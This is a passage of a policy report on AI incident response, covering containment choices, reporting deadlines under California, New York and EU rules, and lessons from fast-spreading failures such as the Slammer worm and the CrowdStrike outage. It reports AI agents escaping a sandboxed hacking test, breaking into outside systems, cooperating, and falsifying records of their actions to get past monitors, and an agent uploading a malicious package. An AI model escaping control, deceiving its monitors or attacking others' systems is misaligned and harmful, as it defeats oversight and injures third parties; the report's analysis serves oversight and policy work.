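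Developers can avoid much of this conflict between stopping an agent and preserving evidence if they start recording before the incident. A language model works from its weights and the text it has been given or has written so far. If the developer has saved both, stopping the agent loses little information about what it did or why. It can still lose the state of the machines the agent was using. Responders can often save that state by freezing a machine with its memory intact, or limit the harm by leaving the machine running but cutting its network connection.

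Stopping first is the better default for an agent under test, provided its logs are stored where it can't alter them. Nobody outside the company depends on the test, and a false alarm wastes some computing time.

The choice is harder for a system in use. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* notes that shutting down a model could disrupt critical services, and that it may be unclear whether the vendor or the customer's head of IT has the authority to do so. Saul (2026), who runs the Amazon Web Services team that helps customers with incidents, advised participants at NIST's workshop to work out beforehand what they can isolate without breaking the service and what they would lose by doing nothing. Japan AISI's worry about needlessly wide suspensions applies here.

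Destroying the model is the most extreme form of containment, and it prevents investigators from examining the model afterward. O'Brien and colleagues include it among the possible corrections, while the October practices call for preserving the model's weights as far as an investigation requires. OpenAI reportedly locked away the weights of its experimental model, which preserves the evidence for investigators but leaves a dangerous model that someone could steal.

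### Plans that set a time limit

Some proposals set time limits for the early stages of a response. A 2025 proposal would have developers notify a US agency within 24 hours, and a 2026 sketch covers the first 72 hours. The timeline of OpenAI's July breach gives some idea of what each limit could achieve.

| If the clock starts at | 24 hours end | 72 hours end | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|---|
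| The alert at 12:03 on 19 July | Midday on 20 July | Midday on 22 July | Notified Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July |
| OpenAI's record of the Medicare breach, by 12 August | By 13 August | By 15 August | Emailed Services Australia on 10 September |

In July, a 24-hour notice might have been due before OpenAI knew that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI could still have reported that agents had escaped a test and were active in its network. Hugging Face had announced three days earlier that an unknown AI agent system had attacked it, so an agency that received OpenAI's report might have connected the two. This is a good reason to send early notices even when they are incomplete, since someone else may have the missing facts.

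A 72-hour plan would have covered the first shutdown, attribution, notification and public disclosure, but not full containment, because OpenAI did not shut down the last related model until 29 July. Such a plan is useful for urgent decisions, but a company that disbands its response team when the three days end may miss later developments.

Neither limit would do much about a failure that nobody recognises. OpenAI's staff saw an agent on the internet without permission in late May, but a time limit that starts when a failure is recognised would not have started then. The time limit would have made the most difference in the Medicare case. Both limits are separate from the deadlines that developers must meet by law.

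### Victims outside the company

The co-founder of Mitiga argues in TechRadar that the October practices offer little to potential victims, to whom his firm sells security services. By his count, about half of the roughly 30 cases that four developers disclosed between July and October reached an outside party.

His most practical objection is that companies typically keep logs for 90 days, while Google took about four months to confirm that Gemini had breached three companies in May. Any of those companies that started looking only after the confirmation could have found its logs already deleted. Services Australia confirmed its flaw 88 days after the breach, so with 90-day logs it would have had two days left to examine them.

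He also points out that developers are told to revoke only credentials under their own control. The victim has to cancel its own keys and look for anything the agent left behind, such as a malicious software package or a note for other agents. The monitoring practice covers four layers but omits identity, that is, the accounts and access tokens an agent uses to act on other people's systems.

To help victims, the agencies ask developers to open a channel for outside reports, notify every party whose systems an agent compromised, and share timelines and transcripts with the victims' own responders. In the invented case, a proper channel could have saved most of the 18 days that the complaint went unread. But this advice relies on the developer to act and doesn't help victims in the weeks before the developer contacts them.

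In early December, CISA issued defensive guidance as government agencies and critical infrastructure faced more AI-driven attacks, according to *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026).

### Why NIST thinks the usual cycle may be incomplete

On 2 November NIST published Internal Report 8621, its account of the May workshop. More than 400 people took part in the workshop, and the report covers both attacks on AI systems and harm from misuse or malfunction, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). In the report, NIST acknowledged that conventional response cycles "may fracture or be incomplete" for AI.

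Speed is one reason. According to MeriTalk, participants warned that automated attacks and agent failures may unfold faster than people can react. Analysing an incident before containing it works only if it doesn't grow much in the meantime. If an agent reaches new machines every few minutes, the team's analysis is out of date by the time the team acts.

Participants also thought that ordinary monitoring may miss a serious failure, because tools that watch networks and logins can show that an agent used a valid password but not that it had decided to ignore its instructions. The workshop's suggestions included recording activity in the model's reasoning and basing containment on an agent's permissions instead of the machine where it runs.

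The report gives the views of workshop attendees and doesn't count how often the usual cycle has failed. The July breach is better evidence of an "incomplete" cycle than of a "fracture", since OpenAI went through the usual steps but restarted its tests too soon. NIST designed the cycle for intruders that an organisation can shut out, and the cycle includes little guidance on when to let the organisation's own agents back in.

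### Exercises and drills

CISA ran an exercise in which more than 50 experts from government and industry practised responding to an AI incident at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia, SecurityWeek reports. The exercise covered events that threaten the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system or of systems connected to it, and one aim was to find ways of sharing information. CISA has also published a playbook on voluntary information sharing, developed with industry and foreign partners. The playbook is a practical result, but it does not show whether anyone would respond faster.

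In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that works with US intelligence agencies, runs role-playing exercises on AI failures. In one, a data scientist discovers bias in the tool that officials are using to decide whether a politically explosive video is fake. The firm's *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026), a slide deck, states that few organisations are prepared for AI failures but gives no figures.

Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes "stand-down drills", in which an organisation tells its agents to stop and then checks that they have lost access to its systems and are doing nothing. Simply discussing a shutdown does not prove that it will work. The organisation should test agents in groups as well as individually, because OpenAI's agents did much of their damage by cooperating.

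Governments can be even less sure that they could stop an agent themselves. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) examines the last resort of cutting a data centre's electricity and concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the US could lawfully do it fast enough. Even if they could, on-site backup power might keep the data centre running, as it did in two recent cases when the grid connection failed. The paper also finds that current proposals address who should decide to stop a system but neglect how to carry out the decision.

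No public result from these exercises shows that a plan shortens the response to an AI failure. The closest to a test is the 20 September escape at OpenAI, which happened after the company had introduced a 30-minute limit for dealing with serious alerts. A person began reviewing the alert within minutes, but the run continued for about two and a half hours. If the alert was serious enough for the limit to apply, staff exceeded the limit by about two hours.

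## Legal deadlines for reporting AI incidents

OpenAI can relax its own 30-minute rule at any time. Legal deadlines are binding, but they apply only to incidents that meet the law's definition. California, New York and the EU together have four sets of rules on reporting AI incidents. Two were not yet in effect when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and Australia's Medicare statistics portal, and the other two did not clearly require OpenAI to report either breach.

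### Who must report, and to whom

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act closely resembles it and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both apply to "frontier developers", meaning those that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations.

The EU has separate incident-reporting rules for high-risk AI systems and the most powerful general-purpose models. Article 73 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as software that helps run critical infrastructure or select job applicants. The European Commission (2025) left the most powerful general-purpose models out of its draft guidance on reporting under that article. A different part of the Act requires the developers of those models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025)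 sets specific deadlines in days. Signing the code is voluntary, and OpenAI has signed it.

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. The revision of the Act that banned non-consensual intimate images also postponed these rules to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duty to report under Article 73 depends on the rules that define a high-risk system, so it presumably takes effect on the same dates.

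The California column in the table follows AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the law. The New York column follows the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* summarises the deadlines in Article 73.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act, Article 73 | EU code of practice |
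|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Starts 1 January 2027 | Postponed to 2027 and 2028 | In effect for companies that signed |
| Who reports | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Providers of high-risk systems, sometimes deployers | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models |
| What starts the clock | Discovering the incident | Determining that it occurred, or learning enough for a reasonable belief | Becoming aware of the incident | Becoming aware of the model's involvement |
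| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days | 15 days |
| Shorter deadlines | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 10 days for a death; 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | 10 days for a death; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach; 2 days for critical infrastructure |
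| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Market surveillance authority where the incident occurred | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| What becomes public | Yearly anonymised summary, from 2027 | Yearly anonymised summary, from 2028 | No duty to publish reports | No duty to publish reports |

In both states, the 24-hour notice goes to an authority appropriate to the danger, such as the police, which may not be the office that collects the other reports. Both states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws, so someone who relies on the official summaries may learn of an incident a year late and without the company's name.

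None of the four requires the developer to tell the affected party. An affected party can file its own report in both states, and Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes a confidential portal open to developers and the public. But the state must review only developers' reports and can choose whether to review the others.

Under Article 73, a deployer must report the incident itself if it can't reach the provider or gets no answer within 24 hours, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*. The authority that receives the report then has seven days to take appropriate measures. The provider must investigate, but until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause, so stopping an agent can conflict with the legal duty to preserve evidence.

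Under the Commission's draft guidance, companies that already report incidents under equivalent rules, such as operators of critical infrastructure, would have to report only breaches of fundamental rights under Article 73. The article's two-day deadline for critical infrastructure could therefore apply to very few incidents.

### What counts as an incident

SB 53 lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

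- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".

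A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) copies these definitions almost word for word.

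SB 53 covers "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" but does not state that the harm itself must reach 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. A prosecutor could therefore argue that the law covers an autonomous cyberattack with smaller losses. The more natural reading is that a catastrophic risk materialises only when a catastrophe happens, and California officials seem to take that view.

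Late amendments to SB 53 limited some categories of reportable incidents to those that "actually result in harm", according to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill. In the final law, only the deception category covers incidents that have not yet caused harm, so most near-misses do not have to be reported.

The AI Act has no threshold of 50 people or $1 billion, and it also covers breaches of fundamental-rights obligations. An incident can qualify even if the system led to the harm only indirectly. Harm to health, property or the environment must be "serious" to qualify. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) notes that this threshold is hard to judge uniformly, particularly for high-risk systems. Two companies could disagree in good faith about whether similar incidents are serious.

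The code of practice adds serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of the model's weights and cyberattacks that involve the model. It is unsettled whether such a breach must also cause one of the harms in the AI Act's definition. If it must, the five-day deadline applies much less often than it first appears to.

### When the clock starts

The similar terms "discovering", "reasonable belief" and "becoming aware" can start the reporting period on different days. In the invented case that opens this account, an engineer read another firm's complaint 18 days after it reached a general inbox. The table assumes that the incident meets every definition.

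| Rule | Possible starting point | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| Article 73, "becomes aware" | 11 March, when the complaint arrives | 26 March |
| Article 73, "becomes aware" | 29 March, when somebody understands it | 13 April |
| New York, "reasonable belief" | 29 March, when the engineer sees the traffic | 1 April |
| New York, "determination" | 31 March, when the logs confirm the source | 3 April |
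| Code of practice, aware of the model's involvement | 31 March, when the logs identify the model | 5 April |
| California, "discovering" | 29 March, when the engineer sees the traffic | 13 April |
| California, "discovering" | 31 March, when the logs confirm the source | 15 April |

On the strictest reading of Article 73, the deadline passed three days before anyone opened the email. A regulator would probably not insist on that reading, although it would give companies a reason to check their email promptly. In its *Guidelines 9/2022* on personal data breaches, the European Data Protection Board treats a company as aware of a breach once it has a "reasonable degree of certainty" that one has occurred. A regulator could apply the same test to AI incidents but is not required to.

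Article 73 also requires the provider to report immediately after it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The 15 days are the outer limit, so a provider that is confident of the cause on day two should not wait until day 15.

New York's wording is the hardest to avoid because the clock can start once a developer has learned facts that would support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, even if nobody there has reached a formal conclusion. California's "discovering" is more open to argument, because a company can say it was still investigating and had not yet discovered that the event was a critical safety incident. New York's law does not specify which of its two starting points applies when they differ, though the earlier one would fit the law's purpose better.

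These laws also do not specify whose knowledge counts as the company's. At both Cruise and OpenAI, some employees knew important facts that colleagues handling the report or the response did not. A court might well treat what an on-call engineer knew as the company's knowledge, but until one does, a developer's lawyers can argue that the company learned of the incident later.

### The Hugging Face breach under each rule

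SB 53 was in force in July 2026, and OpenAI is a frontier developer. According to Mission Local, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report. He was almost certainly right for three of the four categories of reportable incident. The law does describe this kind of conduct, an autonomous cyberattack by agents that had escaped their developer's control, but nobody died or was hurt, and there is no sign of damage close to $1 billion.

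The deception category is less clear. SB 53's exception applies only to this category, and only to tests designed to elicit deception. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* described the exception more broadly than the law does, reporting that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. ExploitGym was a hacking test, and OpenAI did not design it to find out whether agents would mislead their developer. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents had falsified records of their actions, which the exception probably does not cover.

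This doesn't settle whether OpenAI had to report. The deception must also demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, and OpenAI says none of the attempts it saw affected the logs its monitors use. But the law arguably covers a model that "uses deceptive techniques" to subvert monitoring even if it fails. Snow gave his opinion 16 days before OpenAI and the outside researchers published their reports, so he may not have had the best evidence for the other side. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable", which is true but does not address the falsified records.

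If the breach had qualified, OpenAI's 15 days to report it would have run from 20 July, when it linked its agents to the breach at Hugging Face, to 4 August. The period could start on a different date under the deception category, because it would run from when OpenAI discovered that agents had deceived it, regardless of whose systems they had broken into.

New York's law was not in force, and its definitions would have raised the same questions. Its deadline would have been much shorter, at 72 hours. That period would have ended on 22 July if counted from OpenAI's alert on 19 July, or on 23 July if counted from the link with Hugging Face.

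Article 73 did not apply because the rules for high-risk systems had not taken effect, and because an agent taking an internal hacking test is not a high-risk system on the EU market. The AI Act also excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. That exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but OpenAI had meant its agents to stay in a sandbox.

The code of practice came closest to requiring a report. If the breach counted as a serious cybersecurity breach involving OpenAI's model, the company had to report it within five days of learning of the model's involvement, by 25 July. But the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or prototyping before they reach the market, and the model that carried out most of the breach was a research prototype. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also involved, was already on sale,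 but it is unclear whether its role was enough to bring the whole incident under the code.

OpenAI publicly disclosed the breach on 21 July, before any of these dates. KQED reports that a spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities about the breach.

### The Medicare breach under each rule

The Medicare breach fits the definitions even less well. Nobody was hurt, the damage was slight, and nothing published so far suggests that the agent deceived OpenAI's monitors. SB 53 therefore almost certainly did not require a report, even without an exception for testing.

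| Rule | Hugging Face: report required? | Deadline if it had applied | Medicare: report required? | Deadline if it had applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No, according to the state; arguable because of deception | 4 August | No qualifying harm | By 27 August |
| New York RAISE Act | Not in force | 22 or 23 July | Not in force | By 15 August |
| EU Article 73 | Did not apply | 4 August | Did not apply | By 27 August |
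| EU code of practice | Unsettled | 25 July | Unsettled, and probably weaker | By 17 August |

The deadlines for reporting the Medicare breach run from 12 August, by which time OpenAI's security team had recorded it. The breach took place in Australia, which further complicates applying the code. The code does not clearly limit reports to harm inside the EU, but European regulators would have less reason to demand a report on this breach.

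OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach within every hypothetical deadline but missed them all for the Medicare breach. It emailed Services Australia about that breach on 10 September, two weeks after the longest deadline would have expired. A legal deadline, such as the 24-hour limit proposed in 2025, would probably have made the most difference in the Medicare case.

Even a report filed on time would have gone to authorities in California, New York or the European Union. California's law allows officials to pass reports to the governor, the legislature, state agencies and the federal government, but it does not list foreign governments or the owners of affected systems as recipients. Services Australia could have heard about its flawed portal only if someone who received the report had decided to contact the Australian government.

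### Short deadlines and staged reports

The main reason for a short deadline is that other people can use the warning. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) proposes that developers send safety-critical information to governments and other developers, which can then decide how to respond. The events of 2026 support this reasoning. Anthropic and OpenAI went back and checked their logs after the attack on Hugging Face, and a warning about what OpenAI's staff saw in late May might have led them to do so earlier.

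California's system is poorly suited to warning other developers because the law keeps reports confidential and provides no way to share them with those developers. Secrecy makes sense while a flaw is unfixed, and companies probably write more frankly when they know that competitors and plaintiffs' lawyers won't read their reports. But unless the state passes on at least a technical warning, faster reporting mostly helps the state.

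One argument against short deadlines is that early reports are often wrong. OpenAI, for example, later had to correct parts of its 21 July announcement. Another is that writing reports takes people away from the response, since the engineers who understand the logs are usually still trying to stop the agents.

That burden depends on what the first report has to contain. The California and New York laws list only four items: the date, the reasons why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. An engineer could supply most of that in a few minutes, but the company's lawyers would probably want much longer for the reasons why the incident qualifies.

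Staged reporting answers much of the objection, because the developer files a short report quickly and corrects it as the investigation goes on. Article 73 lets a provider send an incomplete first report and complete it later. The code of practice requires an update at least every four weeks until an incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. OpenAI took a similar approach to its public disclosures after the Hugging Face breach.

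The two states allow a developer to amend its report but do not require it to. New York's office has the power to require follow-up reports, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*. It would be sensible for the office to use that power, since a developer that has reported something embarrassing has little reason to volunteer further details.

A required follow-up report may not correct the first one. Cruise's one-day and ten-day reports to the federal road-safety regulator both left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian. Whoever files the later report has to ask the responders what has changed since the first.

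Deadlines that vary by jurisdiction add some work for developers. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* describes the New York law as in tension with the Trump administration's efforts to replace differing state laws with a federal one. New York and California would both let developers comply through a federal reporting standard instead, if it were at least as strict. The October practices from NIST, NSA and CISA would probably not qualify, because they contain no fixed deadline. Unlike California, New York would still require a copy of every report filed under the federal standard.

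### Filings and enforcement up to December 2026

As far as is publicly known, by early December 2026 California had not imposed a penalty under SB 53 or published a count of the reports it had received. Its first annual summary is due from 1 January 2027. The summary may contain very little if the state keeps reading the law as Snow did.

An empty summary would not show that no incidents had happened or that developers were obeying the law. At the August hearing Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation had already pointed out in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law includes no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and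 the attorney general's suspicions.

The penalties are also small for companies of this size. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier draft. OpenAI was spending $1 million every two days searching its old logs. Only the attorney general can seek the California penalty, and only from developers with annual revenue above $500 million, although smaller frontier developers must also report. New York's maximum will be $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to BillTrack50. California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies partly on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which the attorney general can use whether or not an incident was reportable under SB 53.

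The gap has led OpenAI, unexpectedly, to support a stricter law. In August it called for an amendment to require monitoring of models in training or evaluation for conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise its confidential information (Engadget, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). That description fits the attack on Hugging Face and perhaps the Medicare breach. But a monitoring requirement would not itself require reporting, so an amendment would also need to add such conduct to the list of reportable incidents.

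State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the Hugging Face breach. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends SB 53 as a first step but concludes that California must make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Illinois and New York have both drawn on SB 53, so a narrow definition in California can spread to other states.

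Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September, but they do not require developers to have an audit. Nine days later he ordered a group of experts to recommend ways to strengthen California's existing AI safety laws, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. An executive order cannot change a statute, so only the legislature can bring a breach like the one at Hugging Face clearly within SB 53.

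## When software spreads faster than people can respond

Most response plans assume that a failure will stay roughly the same size until people understand it. That assumption fails if the software copies itself, if a company sends a faulty file to millions of machines at once, or if people have already copied something its maker wants back. In January 2003, for example, a computer worm called Slammer infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, whereas the shortest reporting deadline in the AI laws of California, New York and the EU is 24 hours.

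### Software that copies itself

A worm is a program that breaks into a computer and uses it to attack others, often without anyone having to open a file or click on a link. While plenty of vulnerable machines remain, each infected machine infects new ones at a steady rate, so the total doubles at regular intervals:

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/d)

N₀ is the number of infected machines at the start, t is the time since then, and d is the doubling time. The important quantity for responders is t/d, the number of doublings before they act.

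On 19 July 2026, OpenAI took 5 hours 34 minutes from an alert to the first shutdown of its agents' test runs. It has since given staff 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. The table applies both delays to a hypothetical failure that keeps doubling. The example is only an illustration, because OpenAI had started those agents itself and nothing published suggests their number grew this way.

| Doubling time | Growth in 30 minutes | Growth in 5 hours 34 minutes |
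|---|---|---|
| 37 minutes | 1.8-fold | about 520-fold |
| 1 hour | 1.4-fold | about 47-fold |
| 1 day | 1.01-fold | about 1.2-fold |

A response time of five and a half hours is fast enough for a failure that doubles daily but far too slow for one that doubles hourly. The formula also shows that responders must act within about 3.3 doubling times to keep growth below tenfold. They have a little more than three days if the failure doubles daily, and about three hours and 20 minutes if it doubles hourly.

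For Slammer, they would have had 28 seconds. In *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) estimated that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds (±1 second) in the first minute. The worm exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SQL Server database software and fitted into a single 404-byte packet. An infected machine could therefore send a copy to a random internet address and move on to the next without waiting for a reply. Code Red, a worm from 2001, had to wait for replies, and its infections doubled every 37 minutes (top row of the table).

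No real outbreak can follow the formula for long, because it would soon need more computers than exist. A worm that picks addresses at random increasingly hits machines it has already infected. If K is the number of vulnerable machines and r is the initial growth rate, the number infected grows at the rate

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

When half the vulnerable machines are infected, each infected machine infects others at half the original rate. The number of infected machines therefore follows an S-shaped curve, which flattens as it approaches the total number of vulnerable machines.

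Slammer followed this curve at first, but infected machines soon sent so much traffic that they clogged their own connections, and newly infected ones had to compete for the remaining capacity. The worm reached its peak of 55 million attempts per second after about three minutes, and growth slowed from there. Moore and colleagues counted at least 75,000 infected machines. At the initial rate, the worm would have spread from one machine to that many in under two and a half minutes. Saturation delayed it by a few minutes, which was too short to help anyone stop it.

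People responded to the Slammer worm quickly by ordinary standards. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) found in *Inside the Slammer Worm* that many sites were blocking its traffic within an hour. This relieved the congestion but didn't limit the spread, because the worm had already infected almost every machine it could. Detection still came before containment, as in the standard cycle, but there was very little left to contain. Slammer carried no destructive code, yet its traffic alone led to cancelled flights and failed cash machines. The congestion also alerted people to the attack. Moore and colleagues thought that if the worm had stopped sending traffic after ten minutes, it would have taken hours or days just to identify the attack.

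A large language model would be much harder to spread like this. The weights of a leading model can take up hundreds of gigabytes and need expensive hardware to run, so a model that copied itself would soon run short of suitable machines. But an agent can spread something much smaller than itself, perhaps a few kilobytes of code, and the doubling time that matters is then the code's. During a test, for example, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package that real systems installed, although Anthropic's disclosure did not describe it as a worm.

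### One faulty update for everyone

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that monitors computers for signs of an attack. Early on 19 July 2024, the company sent a new configuration file to Windows machines running Falcon. The file supplied 21 values where the program expected 20, so the program tried to read memory it should not have, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) attributes the failure to a bug in the tool meant to check such files before release.

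The table combines that review with CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024).

| Time (UTC) | Event | Time since release |
|---|---|---|
| 19 July, 04:09 | CrowdStrike releases the file | 0 |
| 19 July, 05:27 | CrowdStrike withdraws it | 78 minutes |
| 22 July | CrowdStrike introduces automated repair methods | 3 days |
| 25 July, 00:00 | More than 97% of Windows machines running Falcon are online | Nearly 6 days |
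| 30 July, 00:00 | About 99% are online | Nearly 11 days |

Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that the file affected 8.5 million devices. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to airlines and other organisations that run critical services. If all 8.5 million received the file before CrowdStrike withdrew it, the file reached an average of about 109,000 machines a minute.

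A worm starts with a few victims and multiplies from there, so a fast enough responder can, at least in principle, stop it while it is small. When every connected machine can fetch a faulty file straight away, there is no such early stage, and much of the damage may be done before the first complaint reaches anyone who can act on it.

CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file within 78 minutes, which protected every machine that came online afterwards but did little for those that had already crashed. CrowdStrike's *Tech Alert Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024) acknowledged that some machines could not stay online long enough to download the good version. Someone had to start each of these in safe mode, a stripped-down way of running Windows, and delete the faulty file, as GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices* describes. Staff had to do this by hand on every computer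 unless they could automate it, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage*.

Getting back to 99% took about 200 times as long as withdrawing the file, far longer than the tenfold rule from disaster research would have predicted. CrowdStrike calculated the 99% by comparing the number of Windows machines online with the number a week earlier, including machines that had never crashed. The share of crashed machines still out of action on 30 July was therefore probably higher than 1%, though the total normally varies by about 1% from week to week anyway.

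The usual protection against this kind of failure is to release an update in stages. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1% of these machines and waited two hours, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The company already staged new versions of the Falcon program, and customers could choose to stay a version or two behind. It did not stage configuration files, because they were meant to help Falcon detect new kinds of attack quickly and earlier files of the same type had worked. Customers who wait for an update are exposed to those attacks in the meantime, but a couple of hours would have added little risk. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases for these files and given customers more control over when they receive them.

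### Copies that nobody can recall

The non-profit research organisation LAION published LAION-5B, an index of 5.8 billion links to online images with their captions, which developers used to train image generators. On 19 December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the index contained 1,008 links to known or likely images of child sexual abuse. LAION took it down the same day. LAION later complained that it had first heard about the findings from a journalist, one day before publication, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months (LAION, 2024).

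The takedown stopped new downloads from LAION, but other people already had copies, and LAION could only urge them to delete the index or clean it themselves. It released a version with 2,236 suspect links removed 255 days later, and suggested that people compare it with their old copy and delete whatever was missing. LAION also removed tens of millions of harmless entries, so the comparison doesn't reveal which links are illegal. The cleanup still relied entirely on people choosing to do it.

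Cleaning a dataset also does not change a model that has already learned from it. Thiel said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models". One of these, an older version of the image generator Stable Diffusion, remained easy to find on Hugging Face until the company Runway removed it on 29 August 2024, as ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports. That was more than eight months after Thiel's report. Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation" of unmaintained models, but a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had asked the company only days before why the model was still available, so the timing does not look routine.

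Stable Diffusion 1.5 remained available after Runway deleted it. Comfy-Org's archive page, *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, offers an identical file, and a community account on Hugging Face had posted its own copy by 7 September, nine days after the removal. Hugging Face's counter for that copy showed 3.77 million downloads in April 2025 and 2.36 million in November 2025. Since the figure fell, it must cover a recent period rather than all downloads to date. It also doesn't show how many people used the model, because one automated system can download the same file many times. Even so, the model was plainly still in heavy use more than a year after its withdrawal.

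Taking down the original upload can still be worthwhile. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes removal from hosting sites as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, although determined ones can find a copy elsewhere. The barrier was very low for Stable Diffusion 1.5, because a copy was on the same site under almost the same name.

By 2026, people were copying far more models, and more capable ones. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) identified 3,471 models on Hugging Face from which someone had deliberately removed the safety training. Others had repackaged each of these an average of 2.4 times, often under different accounts and in different formats, so deleting one copy leaves the others available. But three accounts had made 52% of the repackaged versions, so a hosting site could start with those accounts. It is not clear that Hugging Face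 has done this. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, found that the site had taken down one model marketed for cyberattacks but left many similar ones up.

An official release can produce a huge number of copies. Alibaba's Qwen models had been downloaded more than a billion times by January 2026, and other developers had made 113,000 variants, according to the newsletter article *The open-source runway* (Jordamøn, 2026). Alibaba has since kept its most capable new models on its own servers, where it can control them, but it can't recall the earlier ones.

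Open-weight models are no longer far behind the best closed ones, so this now concerns more than the leading closed developers. Moonshot, a Chinese company, concedes that its open-weight Kimi K3 still trails the best closed models overall but claims it beats some of them on particular tasks, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

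The developer of an open-weight model also loses most of its chances to notice a failure. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that nobody can monitor such models centrally. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching its own logs. If the agent had been running on somebody else's computer, OpenAI would have had no logs to search, and the first signal would have had to come from the victim.

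Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, accept that release cannot be undone. They write that if a developer decides after release that a model poses an unacceptable risk, the response must shift to the wider "ecosystem". This includes asking hosting sites to take down copies, warning other developers and helping likely targets defend themselves. This is some progress, since the earlier framework for deployment corrections left out open-weight models, but none of these measures stops a copy that is already running.

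Their more useful advice is about what to do beforehand. They want developers to set a lower limit on dangerous capabilities for open-weight models than for closed ones, and to test what an attacker could get out of a model after modifying it. They also favour filtering hazardous material out of the training data, because users can't reactivate knowledge that a model never acquired, although they can supply it from elsewhere. They recommend releasing models in stages, too. With GLM-5.3, vetted security partners tested the model first, other users then got access through the developer's servers, and the developer released the weights last.

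Z.AI, which makes the GLM models, co-wrote the framework, so it is describing its own release as good practice. Staging is still sensible, but the last stage cannot be undone, as it can in a staged software update. Testers therefore have to find any serious problem before the weights are released.

### When the fix can travel as fast as the fault

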